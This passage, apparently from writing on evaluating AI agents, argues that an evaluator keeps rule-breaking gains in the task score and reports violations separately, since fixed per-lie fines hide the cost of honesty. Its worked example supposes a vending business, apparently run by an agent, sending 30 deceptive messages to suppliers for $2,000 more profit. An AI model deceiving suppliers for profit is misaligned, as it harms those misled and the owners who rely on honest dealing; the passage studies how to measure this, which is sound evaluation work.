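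When breaking a rule produces a real gain, the evaluator should leave that gain in the task score and report the violations beside it. A vending business might earn $14,000 with 30 deceptive messages to suppliers and $12,000 with none, so the honesty rule costs it $2,000. Subtracting a fixed fine for each lie would hide that cost, because a $10 fine would leave the dishonest version $1,700 ahead, while a $100 fine would put it $1,000 behind. If the earnings and the violations are reported separately, the owner can see what honesty costs and decide whether to look for a better way to run the business.
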